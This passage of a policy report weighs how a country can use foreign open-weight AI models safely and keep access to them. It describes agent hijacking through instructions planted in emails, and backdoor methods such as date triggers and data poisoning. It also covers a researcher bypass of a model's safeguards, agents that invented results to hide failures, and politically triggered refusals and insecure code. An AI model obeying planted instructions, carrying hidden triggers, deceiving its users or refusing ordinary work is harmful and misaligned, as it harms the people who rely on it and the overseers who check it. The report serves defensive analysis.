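The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules. It excuses developers of open models from some duties, such as writing technical documentation for regulators, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes that risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can designate other models as well. Developers of such models, open or not, have to test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity.

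The threshold is a tenth of the one in China's draft catalogue, low enough to cover the largest Chinese models, though it may miss GLM-5.3. With 40 billion active parameters and six operations per parameter per token, the model would need about 42 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations. Further training on practice tasks adds to the total. But Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score through fine-tuning alone. A compute threshold can easily miss a change like that, so coverage depends largely on whether the Commission uses its power to designate models by what they can do.

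A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes how developers can comply with the Act. According to the code, developers can hardly monitor an open model after release, so they should concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to companies that build on the model. Mistral has reportedly committed to the code.

The Commission can fine a developer or order it to withdraw a model, but neither removes copies already downloaded, so the rules can prevent harm only if they affect the decision to publish. A Chinese developer with few European customters might respond by excluding Europe from its licence. European companies would then lose the legal right to use the weights, but criminals could still download them.

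### Opening models in steps

Özcan and colleagues want developers to open models in proportion to their tested safety. Models that pose little risk would face few restrictions. A developer with a more capable model would need stronger evidence that it could manage the danger before widening access. For the riskiest models, the Centre for Future Generations suggests letting approved researchers either download the weights, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank share patient data, or work with the model in a closed environment that never releases the weights. Government AI safety institutes would lead in setting the thresholds.

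The idea fits the evidence on marginal risk and the lag. A developer could wait until defenders had used a new capability to repair important software, and publish once the weights added less to what attackers already had. But the tests would have to cover a copy with refusals removed and good scaffolding added, because attackers would use one. Restricting downloads might not contain the weights, since a single recipient could leak them publicly. European thresholds can also do little about a Chinese company that publishes first.

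The added safety would mean a longer wait for importers. If Moonshot had held back Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights for another six months, the lag at publication would have grown from about two months to about eight. An importer on the list of approved users could avoid the wait, but it would then depend on whoever controlled the list.

The pressure for such limits will probably grow with each generation of models. A model that could break into a defended hospital network on its own would add a great deal to a criminal's abilities, whereas one that can only draft letters adds almost nothing. If the developer misjudged the more capable model, it could not undo the release. The insurer would benefit about equally from either model, since its claims need no hacking skill. Developers will therefore probably stop releasing the weights of models with the strongest cyber or biological skills first, while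 models for routine work should remain much easier to publish.

A serious attack could change that pattern. The Centre for Future Generations compares open models with nuclear power, where accidents changed public opinion and regulation for decades. If criminals used an open model to shut down hospitals or a power grid, governments might restrict releases much more broadly, and importers could lose access to new versions of harmless models with little warning.

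## Whether an importer can trust foreign weights

Even an importer with no interest in hacking must consider what a foreign model might do inside its systems. People arguing about Chinese models often conflate four dangers. Self-hosting, or running the weights on the importer's own machines, fully addresses only one of them.

| Danger | Example | Effect of self-hosting |
|---|---|---|
| Data goes to a foreign company | A clerk pastes a medical claim into DeepSeek's app | Removes it |
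| Malicious files or code come with the model | A downloaded file installs spyware when an engineer opens it | Leaves it, on the importer's own machines |
| The model has flaws or political bias | An assistant obeys an instruction that a fraudster put in an email | Leaves it |
| The model has a hidden trigger | A coding model starts adding security holes after a certain date | Leaves it |

### Data and files

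Customers of a foreign app or API send their text abroad, where foreign law applies and the company's mistakes can expose it. The security firm Wiz found an exposed DeepSeek database in January 2025, according to VentureBeat. An insurer that runs the weights on its own server sends nothing to DeepSeek, because weights cannot open a network connection by themselves. If it rents access from a hosting company, it has to trust that company instead.

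Some model files can run code as well as store weights. A file in pickle, an older Python format for saving models, can run any code its author included as soon as someone loads it. Safetensors, a newer format, stores only data. F5 Labs, the research arm of a security company, advises companies to prefer data-only formats, verify where a model came from, stay on one trusted version, and scan and test everything in isolation first. These are ordinary software security precautions, and they work equally well for models from any country. They matter most for copies that strangers have compressed or fine-tuned.

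### Agents that obey the wrong person

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. Suppose a fraudster sends the insurer a claim with an extra line instructing the assistant to forward the latest login code to an outside address. A robust model treats the line as part of the claim, but a weak one follows it. Security researchers call this kind of attack agent hijacking.

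In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on frontier American models to follow planted instructions. In a simulated office, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. The older R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37 percent of tests, compared with 4 percent for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* reports that attackers got DeepSeek V3.1 to send phishing emails in 48 percent of cases and GPT-5 in none. CAISI ran the weights on its own machines, so self-hosting would not have prevented these failures.

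The US Commerce Secretary, whose department includes CAISI, used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. But CAISI has also published results that favour a Chinese model, GLM-5.2. In July 2026 it tested the model by hiding attacks in emails, calendar events and documents. CAISI chose the most effective of 31 public attacks for each situation, and none of them hijacked the model. It then used software that keeps devising new attacks against a particular model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open models but not as long as the closed American ones. CAISI tested the closed models with their external filters on and GLM-5.2 without any, so an importer might narrow the difference by adding filters.

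Weak resistance to hijacking is therefore a flaw measured in particular models, and a newer Chinese model can be largely free of it. Importers need results for the exact model they plan to use, and these are not always available. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, covers only capability and cost. Even a good result can become outdated, because new attacks may succeed where known ones fail. In earlier experiments, CAISI found that a Claude model that resisted known attacks was hijacked far more often by new ones.

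Agents can also mislead their users without any attacker. A Reuters review of more than 200 documents, published in The Straits Times as *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, identified at least 20 studies since 2025 of deception and similar behaviour in agents running on Chinese models. In one case, agents hid their failure to finish a task by inventing results and files. A researcher at Redwood Research, an American safety non-profit, told Reuters that American companies see the same warning signs.

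### Censorship that comes with the weights

CAISI also checked how often DeepSeek's answers repeated misleading claims of the Chinese Communist Party. TechRepublic reports that on one set of questions, V3.1 repeated them in 5 percent of English answers and 12 percent of Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models. In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on a larger set of questions. Its answers agreed with about 26 percent of party talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The two sets of figures are not comparable, but both show much more bias in Chinese than in English. A ministry that tests a model only in English could miss most of the bias its Chinese-speaking citizens would encounter.

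Researchers have found traces of this bias inside the models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a method that compares the internal activity of two models and finds patterns present in only one. In DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, the method found a pattern associated with agreement with the Chinese government. To measure how this pattern affects answers, the researchers strengthened or weakened it while the models answered 30 neutral questions on topics such as Tiananmen Square and Taiwan.

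Chinese law gives developers a reason to build this bias in. Origin, a security company, notes that developers must file lists of blocked keywords and test questions with regulators, who test the model before its launch. But censorship can disappear when someone builds a new model from a Chinese one. The American company CTGT trained a model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash and asked both about Uyghur detention camps. The answer from DeepSeek's model was that there was no evidence the camps existed, while the answer from CTGT's model described "internment-type facilities", according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*.

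The bias hardly matters to an insurer that uses the model to draft replies to claims. It could matter to a bank that asks the model about risk in the Chinese property market, and it matters a great deal to a school system.

### Political terms and insecure code

A harder problem is bias that affects tasks with no political content. The main evidence is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The security company wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the user, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". It sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. Another language model then rated the security of the code, and its ratings matched a human expert's on 91 percent of a sample of 85 responses.

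CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when the prompt didn't describe the user. The rate rose to 27.2 percent (68 of 250 responses) when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike picked this example from 120 descriptions, so chance probably exaggerates the effect somewhat. But the company also found statistically significant effects for mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, which are unlikely to be a coincidence.

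R1 also refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. In some cases it planned the whole program in its reasoning, then refused in its final answer. CrowdStrike used the raw weights, so no outside filter could have caused the refusals.

FDD (2025), an American think tank, presented CrowdStrike's findings as part of a growing threat of influence and espionage. But CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not train R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training taught R1 to associate certain names with bad things, and that this affected the code it writes. That explanation fits the evidence better than sabotage does, because a saboteur would have little reason to choose trigger words that any critic of China would try first, or to make a model refuse openly.

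Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, looked for a similar effect in newer models in *What's in America's Code?* (2026). It asked four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6 to write the same programs for an unnamed user and for a US federal agency. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder produced 130 percent more vulnerabilities for the agency than for the unnamed user. DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 produced 5 to 20 percent more, Kimi K2.5 showed no change, and Claude produced 18 percent fewer. Kimi's code had the fewest vulnerabilities overall, fewer than Claude's, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*.

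The Qwen result deserves a follow-up, but the study is not conclusive. Because of refusals, Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities, and those were spread over five models and many kinds of user. The 130 percent figure compares an American agency with an unspecified user, so it does not show that Qwen treats Americans worse than other governments. Booz Allen also sells this kind of testing and wants the government to ban the models. Even so, it found no backdoors in the code and says it has no proof that the flaws are deliberate.

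### How someone could plant a trigger

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a hidden trigger appears, such as a certain word, date or situation. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, made the danger widely known. *SilentCall* (2026) recounts that the researchers built models that produced harmful text when given a cue such as a particular year, and that the behaviour survived safety training.

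*SilentCall* applies the idea to agents. It fine-tuned an open-weight model on pairs of conversations that were identical except that one had a system date in 2026 and an extra command that sent data to an outsider. The model learned to associate the date with the command. An attacker using this method would never have to contact the victim, because the date would arrive on its own. The attack would also bring back the first danger, since a self-hosted agent with internet access can send data abroad.

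Someone other than the developer can also plant a trigger, because most training text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested how much bad text an attacker would need. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, mixing in 100, 250 or 500 documents, each containing some normal text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase and wrote normally otherwise.

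Before this study, researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models safer. For the largest model in the study, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016 percent. The result may not extend to the models importers want most, because Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study, and gibberish is much easier to teach than a subtle security hole. But when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, the number of bad examples again mattered more than their share of the data.

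A model's size does not seem to prevent someone from deliberately planting a backdoor either. The trading firm Jane Street put triggers into three copies of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and invited the public to find them. zxsimon reports in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* that planting the triggers apparently took 20,000 hours of chip time. At $2 an hour, that would cost $40,000 for all three models. Contestants had the complete weights, but zxsimon's team made no progress at first when it used software to send the models a wide variety of prompts.

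### Looking for sabotage in published models

Nobody has publicly documented a backdoor in a major Chinese model, according to August 2026 reporting by Rest of World, summarised in Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI* (2026). Semafor also says that solid evidence has never supported the fear of backdoors. Datasaur (2026), a company that helps customers use open models, reports that the security company HiddenLayer examined DeepSeek-R1 and found no country-specific backdoor. Origin looked for signs that any government gives its AI companies ready-made backdoors and found none.

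This is weaker reassurance than it sounds, because a well-made trigger would be hard to find. It is still some reassurance, because thousands of researchers have examined these models closely, and they did find the censorship. A developer would also take a large risk by planting a trigger in published weights, because it could not withdraw the evidence and a single discovery anywhere could ruin its business. A government might accept that risk on a company's behalf if the target were valuable enough, so defence ministries have more to fear than insurers.

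Chinese models could also cause harm that nobody in China intended, for example if a security flaw exposed the login codes of an insurer's customers. CNAS (2026), the think tank behind the index of national AI projects, argues that widespread use of these models spreads their security flaws and political bias "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". The evidence from DeepSeek supports this.

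### Why a clean inspection proves little

An importer can't test every possible trigger. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10²⁰ possible four-token phrases, which would take more than 3,000 years to check at a billion tests per second. A trigger can also be a date, a topic or a combination of events.

Detection methods therefore look for traces of a trigger. One method gets a model to repeat examples it memorised in training, looks for recurring strings, and tests which ones change the model's behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that this method detected 36 of 41 models with planted triggers that always produced the same output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. For triggers that made a model write insecure code, which are more realistic, it found a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

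If an importer believes that one model in 100 has a trigger, a clean result would lower that risk to about one in 800, because the method misses 5 of 41 triggers, or about 12 percent. This estimate holds only if the trigger resembles those in the experiment, where the largest model had 14 billion parameters. An attacker who knew the method could also train a trigger to avoid it.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that can provide clues to a trigger without activating it. One of its test models repeated a hateful phrase whenever a prompt began with a special deployment marker. The method's top results were prompts such as "you are now deployed", which did not activate the trigger but would help an investigator narrow the search for it.

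A fine-tune is easier to check than an original model because an investigator can compare its weights with those of its base. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) argues that a backdoor trigger can be read from a fine-tune's weights. No clean version of DeepSeek V4 or Kimi K3 exists for comparison. The same paper cites theoretical work showing that, in some kinds of model, an attacker can hide a backdoor that no practical test will find. A search may find a trigger, but no current method can prove that a large model has none.

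### What an importer can do

Testing works well for flaws that appear in ordinary use. If the insurer runs 3,000 typical claims through a model and finds no serious error, it can be 95 percent confident that the rate of serious errors on such claims is below 0.1 percent. Smaller effects take many repetitions to detect. A tester needs about 400 responses with the political term and 400 without it to have an 80 percent chance of noticing an increase like the one CrowdStrike found, from 19 to 27.2 percent. Booz Allen says most companies run each prompt only once before they approve a model. Importers also have to do much of this work themselves, because many Chinese developers withhold details of their safety tests, according to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*.

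Fine-tuning can correct known faults, such as refusals on political topics, but it is unreliable against unknown ones. Souly and colleagues found that a trigger weakened slowly over at least 1,700 further training steps on clean text. An insurer that fine-tunes for one pass on 3,000 claims in batches of 32 takes only 94 steps. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports experiments in which training designed to remove hidden behaviour removed triggers better than ordinary safety training, even when the researchers did not know the trigger. Building a new model by distillation is also unreliable. CTGT's model lost DeepSeek's censorship, but in CrowdStrike's coding tests a smaller model distilled from R1 often showed stronger bias than the original.

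Isolation and limits on permissions are more dependable because they work whatever is in the weights. The insurer can run the model on a server with no route to the internet, so a command like the one in *SilentCall* has nowhere to send data. It can let the assistant see only one claim at a time, let it draft replies but not send them, and require a person to approve every payment. A hijacked or sabotaged model could then spoil a draft but not empty the claims database. Each limit also makes the assistant less useful, especially if the insurer wants it to work unsupervised.

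Companies can also monitor the model while it runs. *SilentCall* proposes checking each command an agent tries to execute, which doesn't require access to the weights. Importers that have the weights can also read the model's internal activity. In models built for experiments, simple classifiers trained on this activity predicted almost perfectly when a model would misbehave, even though they were trained without examples of the trigger. Nobody knows how well this would work against a trigger that a capable attacker had designed to evade it.

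These measures protect a coding assistant's users less well. The model can run on an isolated server, but people install the code it writes on other machines, along with any security flaws. In Booz Allen's tests, standard scanners missed many of these flaws. An importer that writes software for banks or power grids therefore needs experts to review the code, which uses up some of the money it saved by choosing a cheap model.

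### The same dangers in closed models

Washington and Beijing now warn against each other's AI (TNW, *China and the US are now warning against each other’s AI*), and a middle power has to consider both warnings. A closed American model does not avoid all four dangers. The insurer's data goes to a foreign company by design. There are no model files to infect the insurer's machines, but the model can still have flaws and bias. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that researchers found GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Closed developers also train on the public web, where anyone can plant 250 documents.

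Customers of a closed model have fewer ways to check it. They can't search the weights for triggers, read the model's internal activity or cut it off from the internet. They usually can't be sure the model they tested last month is the one they are using today. A developer, or a government with power over it, could change how the service treats one customer and later change it back, leaving that customer with no evidence. Published weights are the same for everyone, so a flaw one researcher finds is a warning to all users.

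CAISI's evidence suggests that closed models resist hijacking better, and their developers fix flaws faster. Those developers also sign contracts and have reputations to protect. For an assistant that reads emails from strangers and acts on them, these advantages may outweigh the ability to inspect the weights. For confidential records on an isolated server, a well-tested Chinese model is probably safer than a closed one. An importer that distrusts both American and Chinese companies can run American or European open weights in the same isolation, if it can accept a longer lag behind the frontier.

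## What importers keep if releases stop, and how other access compares

An importer that has tested and isolated a foreign model can keep using it as long as it has machines to run it on. The supply of better models is less secure. It would end if companies found that publishing no longer helped their business, if Beijing refused licences under the export rules it proposed in October, or if governments restricted releases because of misuse.

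### How a held model ages

Suppose the last open model is L months behind the frontier when it comes out. An importer that keeps this model is L + t months behind after t months. If developers instead continue to release open models every r months, each L months behind the frontier at release, the lag ranges from L to L + r and averages L + r/2.

If the last open model comes out five months behind the frontier, as Kimi K2.6 did in April 2026, the importer will be 17 months behind after a year without releases. With a new model every four months, each also five months behind at release, it would have stayed between five and nine months behind.

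The size of a 17-month gap in capability depends on how fast closed models improve. The best closed score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 150.0 in August 2025 to 159.4 in April 2026, or about 1.1 points a month. At that pace, the gap would be about 19 points. Epoch's averages for early 2026 put open models 8 points and four months behind, which implies a pace of two points a month and a 17-month gap of about 34 points. That pace is probably too high, because Epoch measured the lag by a standard generous to open models. Both results are extrapolations, but even the lower one is more than twice Epoch's average gap of 8 points.

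The formula describes the worst case, in which every developer stops publishing. If only Chinese developers stopped, importers could turn to American open models, which trailed the best Chinese one by almost three months in early December. If American developers kept their own lag steady, their models would match an importer's copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro by late February 2027. The importer could then switch, having lost about three months. This assumes American companies continue to publish and could manage without the Chinese weights some of them now build on.

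### Which products age fastest

Cyber defence would suffer most. Leicht expects attackers to use stolen models, jailbroken closed models and near-frontier open ones, so a defender with a 17-month-old model could face opponents with current ones. But if releases stopped worldwide, criminals who depend on downloads would have the same old models as the defender, and the danger would come from states and skilled groups that can access closed models.

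Products that compete on capability would be affected next. Customers of a coding assistant built on open weights can compare it with a rival product in an afternoon, and they would probably leave an ageing assistant as quickly as many users left Llama.

Document work that changes little would be affected least. The think tank ORF Middle East argues that buyers choose on price once a model is good enough. The insurer could keep its assistant until 2028 or later, but someone would have to supply it with rules and prices newer than its training data.

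Even document work gets harder when the writers are trying to deceive or overwhelm the reader. Leicht warns that AI-written filings, legal challenges and fake media could overwhelm governments with weak AI. An insurer could face the same problem with invented claims, so it might keep an old model to write replies and pay for a new one to detect fraud. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a June 2026 workshop, finds that national plans often don't specify which tasks need frontier AI and which can use "good enough" AI.

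### What it costs to keep a large model running

Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters. Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide for users of a Bulgarian computing cluster, explains how to run it on one machine with eight Nvidia H200 chips. The four-bit version takes up 594 gigabytes on disk and about 640 of the machine's 1,128 gigabytes of chip memory. The model also fits on eight of the newer B200 chips, according to Lambda, which rents them out.

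SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K2.6 on B200* puts the cost of a B200 at $1.73 an hour for a very large cloud company and $2.60 at retail rental prices. Kimi K3 needs at least 16 of these chips, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). Running all day for a year, the chips cost:

| Model | B200 chips | Large cloud company | Retail rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 8 | $121,000 | $182,000 |
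| Kimi K3 | 16 | $242,000 | $364,000 |

Each token is very cheap when the machine is busy. SemiAnalysis measured 3,449 tokens a second per chip while each user received 50 tokens a second, which works out at $0.21 per million tokens at the retail price. But suppose the insurer handles 10,000 claims a day at 9,000 tokens each, or 90 million tokens in total. The rented machine costs $499 a day however much it is used, so the insurer pays about $5.50 per million tokens, 26 times the price at full load. It would do better to share the machine with other companies, use a hosting company or choose a smaller model.

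The importer also needs staff. The website AI Tech Connect estimates that setting up a hosting system takes two to four months of an engineer's time, and that maintaining it takes 30 to 50 percent of a full-time post. At a British salary cost of £100,000 a year, maintenance costs £30,000 to £50,000 a year. This rough figure looks low for a service that has to work at night and at weekends, because one part-time engineer cannot be on call all week.

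Model weights do not degrade, but the software that runs them needs maintenance. Discoverer's guide tells users to install one exact version of vLLM, an open-source program for running models, because Moonshot checked Kimi K2.6 with that version. If a security hole is later found in it, the importer has to move the model to a newer version and test it again, or leave the hole open and rely on isolation. Volunteers do much of this work while a model is popular, but a few years after the last release, the importer might have to pay for it. The importer should also store its own copies of the weights, the licence, the software and any code that came with the model, in case the download sites remove them.

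Chips eventually need replacing, and a country that depends on American chips needs the US government's permission to buy more. New chips also make an old model cheaper to run. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar*, running the model on the older H200 costs 10 to 36 percent more per token than on the B200, depending on how fast each user needs an answer.

### How to make models easier to change

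An importer can prepare for an interruption by building scaffolding that works with several models. The insurer's application would send every request in a standard format to one internal service, which would pass it to whichever model the insurer had chosen.

Switching models is sometimes easy. Kimi K2.6 has the same architecture as K2.5, and Moonshot told users they could reuse their existing setup. Kimi K3 has a new architecture, builds its prompts with a special program, and needs a new parser, which is software that separates the model's reasoning, its answer, and its commands to other programs. vLLM supported these changes on the day Moonshot published the weights, so an application that used vLLM's standard interface could keep its request format, but the insurer would still need twice as many B200 chips.

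A standard interface cannot guarantee that the new model will behave like the old one. Before each change the insurer has to check:

- accuracy on its own past claims, in every language it uses
- whether the model writes correct commands for the claims database
- what it refuses, and whether it obeys instructions hidden in a claim
- speed, memory use and the number of tokens per claim

It also has to repeat its fine-tuning and its search for hidden triggers, with the same limits as before.

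AI Tech Connect estimates that this work takes about a week for a team that hosts its own model, and says that better open models arrive every six weeks. A team that adopted all of them would spend almost nine weeks a year switching models. Switching twice a year would take two weeks, but the team's lag would then vary between L and L + 6 months, however often developers released new models.

### Leicht's three levels of risk

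At Leicht's first level, the seller worsens its terms by raising prices or no longer offering the full-strength model, as any software company might. The remedy is being able to switch suppliers, so he recommends scaffolding that accepts different models and data-centre deals that don't tie a country to one developer.

At the second level, supply runs short. Models need chips to answer queries, and a developer may prefer to use those chips for training or for customers at home. Leicht compares this to an oil cartel cutting production, and warns that a seller can always blame a shortage its contract doesn't cover. Importers can spread their demand over data centres in several countries or build their own.

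The third level is a complete cut-off. Leicht thinks that no country can fully protect itself against one at a bearable cost, but that countries can limit the damage by running their most sensitive systems in their own secure data centres and keeping a weaker developer in business at home or in an allied country.

He also writes that nobody can stockpile AI capability. That is true of API access, but downloaded weights are a kind of stockpile. The importer can still run short of chips to use them.

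Ordinary API contracts protect importers best at the first level, because several companies sell similar models, but offer little protection at the second. Leicht's May 2026 essay *Cut Off* points out that a software company can serve one more customer for almost no money, while an AI developer needs scarce chips to do so. He reports that Anthropic was so short of chips that it sought capacity from its rival xAI. He predicted that chip shortages, security fears and political bargaining would soon restrict access to the best models. A month later, the US government showed how quickly access could be restricted.

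### The June 2026 order on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor. It later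 found that weaker models, including the open Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit.

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The department's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. Its older models stayed available.

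Rozenshtein calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The department used an "is informed" letter, which takes effect without public notice, to notify a single company that it now needs a licence. It is doubtful that the law allowed this. Fable's users receive its answers but not its weights, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department had treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument.

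Allied countries took the order as a warning. Politicians in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands called for more control over their countries' access to AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) cites such calls from politicians as different as the French centrist Gabriel Attal and the Dutch nationalist Geert Wilders. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that within a week, more than 100 American and allied security experts had signed an open letter asking the US government to lift the controls.

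Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, which the commerce secretary called "certain trusted partners" in a letter, according to Fortune (2026). On 30 June the department withdrew the controls, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day, 19 days after the 12 June letter. Anthropic's other security partners, American and foreign, had to wait for Mythos while the company discussed their access with the government.

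When Fable came back, Anthropic had added a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also stopped harmless coding requests more often, and those went to the older Opus 4.8 instead. So customers who had lost access got it back on slightly worse terms. Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

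OpenAI was also affected that month. It had limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, called Washington's approach volatile.

### Agreements that trade data centres for access

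Leicht's main proposal is a long-term agreement between an importing government and a major developer. It would set out what the government receives and guarantee minimum conditions for the developer's contracts with the country's businesses. OpenAI's Stargate deals with individual countries are an early form of such an agreement, but he considers most of them too limited to supply a whole economy.

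To get such a guarantee, the importer has to offer something the developer needs. Leicht suggests hosting data centres: the country would offer land, fast permits and cheap electricity, and the developer would promise the country's businesses the same models American businesses get. In an 80,000 Hours interview, he estimated that a gigawatt of capacity built within one to two years would be a good basis for a deal. If the developer broke its promise, the country could cut the electricity and leave it with an expensive building it couldn't use. If Washington tried to restrict access, the developer and its suppliers would have a reason to lobby against it, because their money would be at stake.

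Reed recorded that interview on 19 June, while Fable was still switched off, and asked why anyone should trust such a deal. Leicht called Fable a "red herring". His agreements promise foreign customers the same access as American ones, and in June Fable was unavailable to both.

This is a fair answer about economic competition, since a German software company lost no ground to American rivals that had also lost Fable. But the order applied only to foreigners, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell which customers were foreign. A developer that learned to check nationality could obey the next order and keep serving Americans. The staged return of Mythos 5 already gave a group of American organisations access before any foreign one.

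Leicht accepts that equal commercial access would not cover restricted models like Mythos. For those, he thinks allied governments and companies would have to meet American security standards, including limits on their ties to China. Reed mentioned a Wired report that the June order was partly a reaction to Anthropic giving Mythos to a South Korean telecoms company with alleged Chinese ties. If so, one customer's connections can put a whole country's access at risk.

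It is also unclear how much a foreign data centre would have helped in June. Anthropic already had strong reasons to want its best model back on sale worldwide, but it could not prevent the order. Commercial pressure probably did help to end the order quickly.

Britain has had trouble with this kind of agreement before. It signed a technology deal with the United States that included data centres. Leicht says that American negotiators then brought food safety standards into the talks, and that OpenAI withdrew from part of its British project, citing copyright rules and energy prices. He therefore prefers contracts with developers to treaties with Washington. Stanford FSI adds that many countries do not currently see the United States as a credible long-term partner, and that a country may be able to use its leverage only once before its partner finds another supplier. Countries without cheap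 energy, valuable data or a large market may have no leverage.

### Closed models in domestic data centres

A government could also ask a developer to run its closed model inside the country. This protects well against shortages if the contract reserves the chips for local customers, and it keeps confidential data within the country's borders. Leicht recommends it for national security work if the country can protect the building. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model, so developers have good reason to refuse a poorly guarded site.

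Hosting a closed model locally offers much weaker protection against a cut-off. The June order depended on users' nationality, so a server in Paris would not have kept Fable running for French users. A local copy could even be in a worse legal position than access over the internet. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest case for export controls because they are the technology itself, while it is disputed whether answers sent over the internet are exports at all. A company that installs its weights abroad would therefore find it harder to challenge an order. The importer would be safer if its contract let it keep running the installed copy after a dispute, but a developer that treats its weights as its main asset is unlikely to agree.

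### A weaker model as a fallback

In case of a complete cut-off, Leicht suggests that European countries treat Mistral as a shared fallback, which might also bring it enough business to survive. *Against Comparative Advantage* goes further and proposes state-backed laboratories that train open models with the support of domestic companies. American models would remain the first choice, but the domestic model would always be available. Even if nobody used it, having a decent alternative would help buyers negotiate a better price.

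Some countries have started building their own models. Brookings reports that 44 companies and organisations have invested in Japan's Noetra project. South Korea produced eight of the models that Epoch AI listed as notable for 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. It added four more in the first half of 2026.

Such a model is hard to keep close enough to the frontier to be useful. Leicht told Reed that a developer can follow the frontier in two ways. It can do all its own research, which costs almost as much as leading and produces a model that few customers want, or it can copy and distil the leaders' models, which requires access to them. A developer that relied on copying would fall behind if a crisis cut off that access, which is when its model would be needed. Mistral also depends on Nvidia's chips and on Microsoft for money and customers, so it could not easily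 replace American suppliers in a serious dispute with Washington.

As an example of what happens when governments protect national products, Leicht describes French civil servants who start each meeting by struggling with an approved video tool, then give up and phone each other. He also doubts that any finance ministry would pay its share of the $500 billion for a frontier model built by allied democracies.

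Open weights that a country already holds are a much cheaper fallback, and Brookings recommends keeping them for times when access to closed models is restricted. Renting one machine to run Kimi K2.6 costs less than $200,000 a year. The model would fall further behind newer ones over time, but a domestic developer could slow this by training it further, as many national projects already do. A country that rules out Chinese weights for defence could do the same with Amazon's Ergo or Meta's Muse Spark Open.

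The channels protect importers against different things:

| Channel | Worse terms | Restricted supply | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
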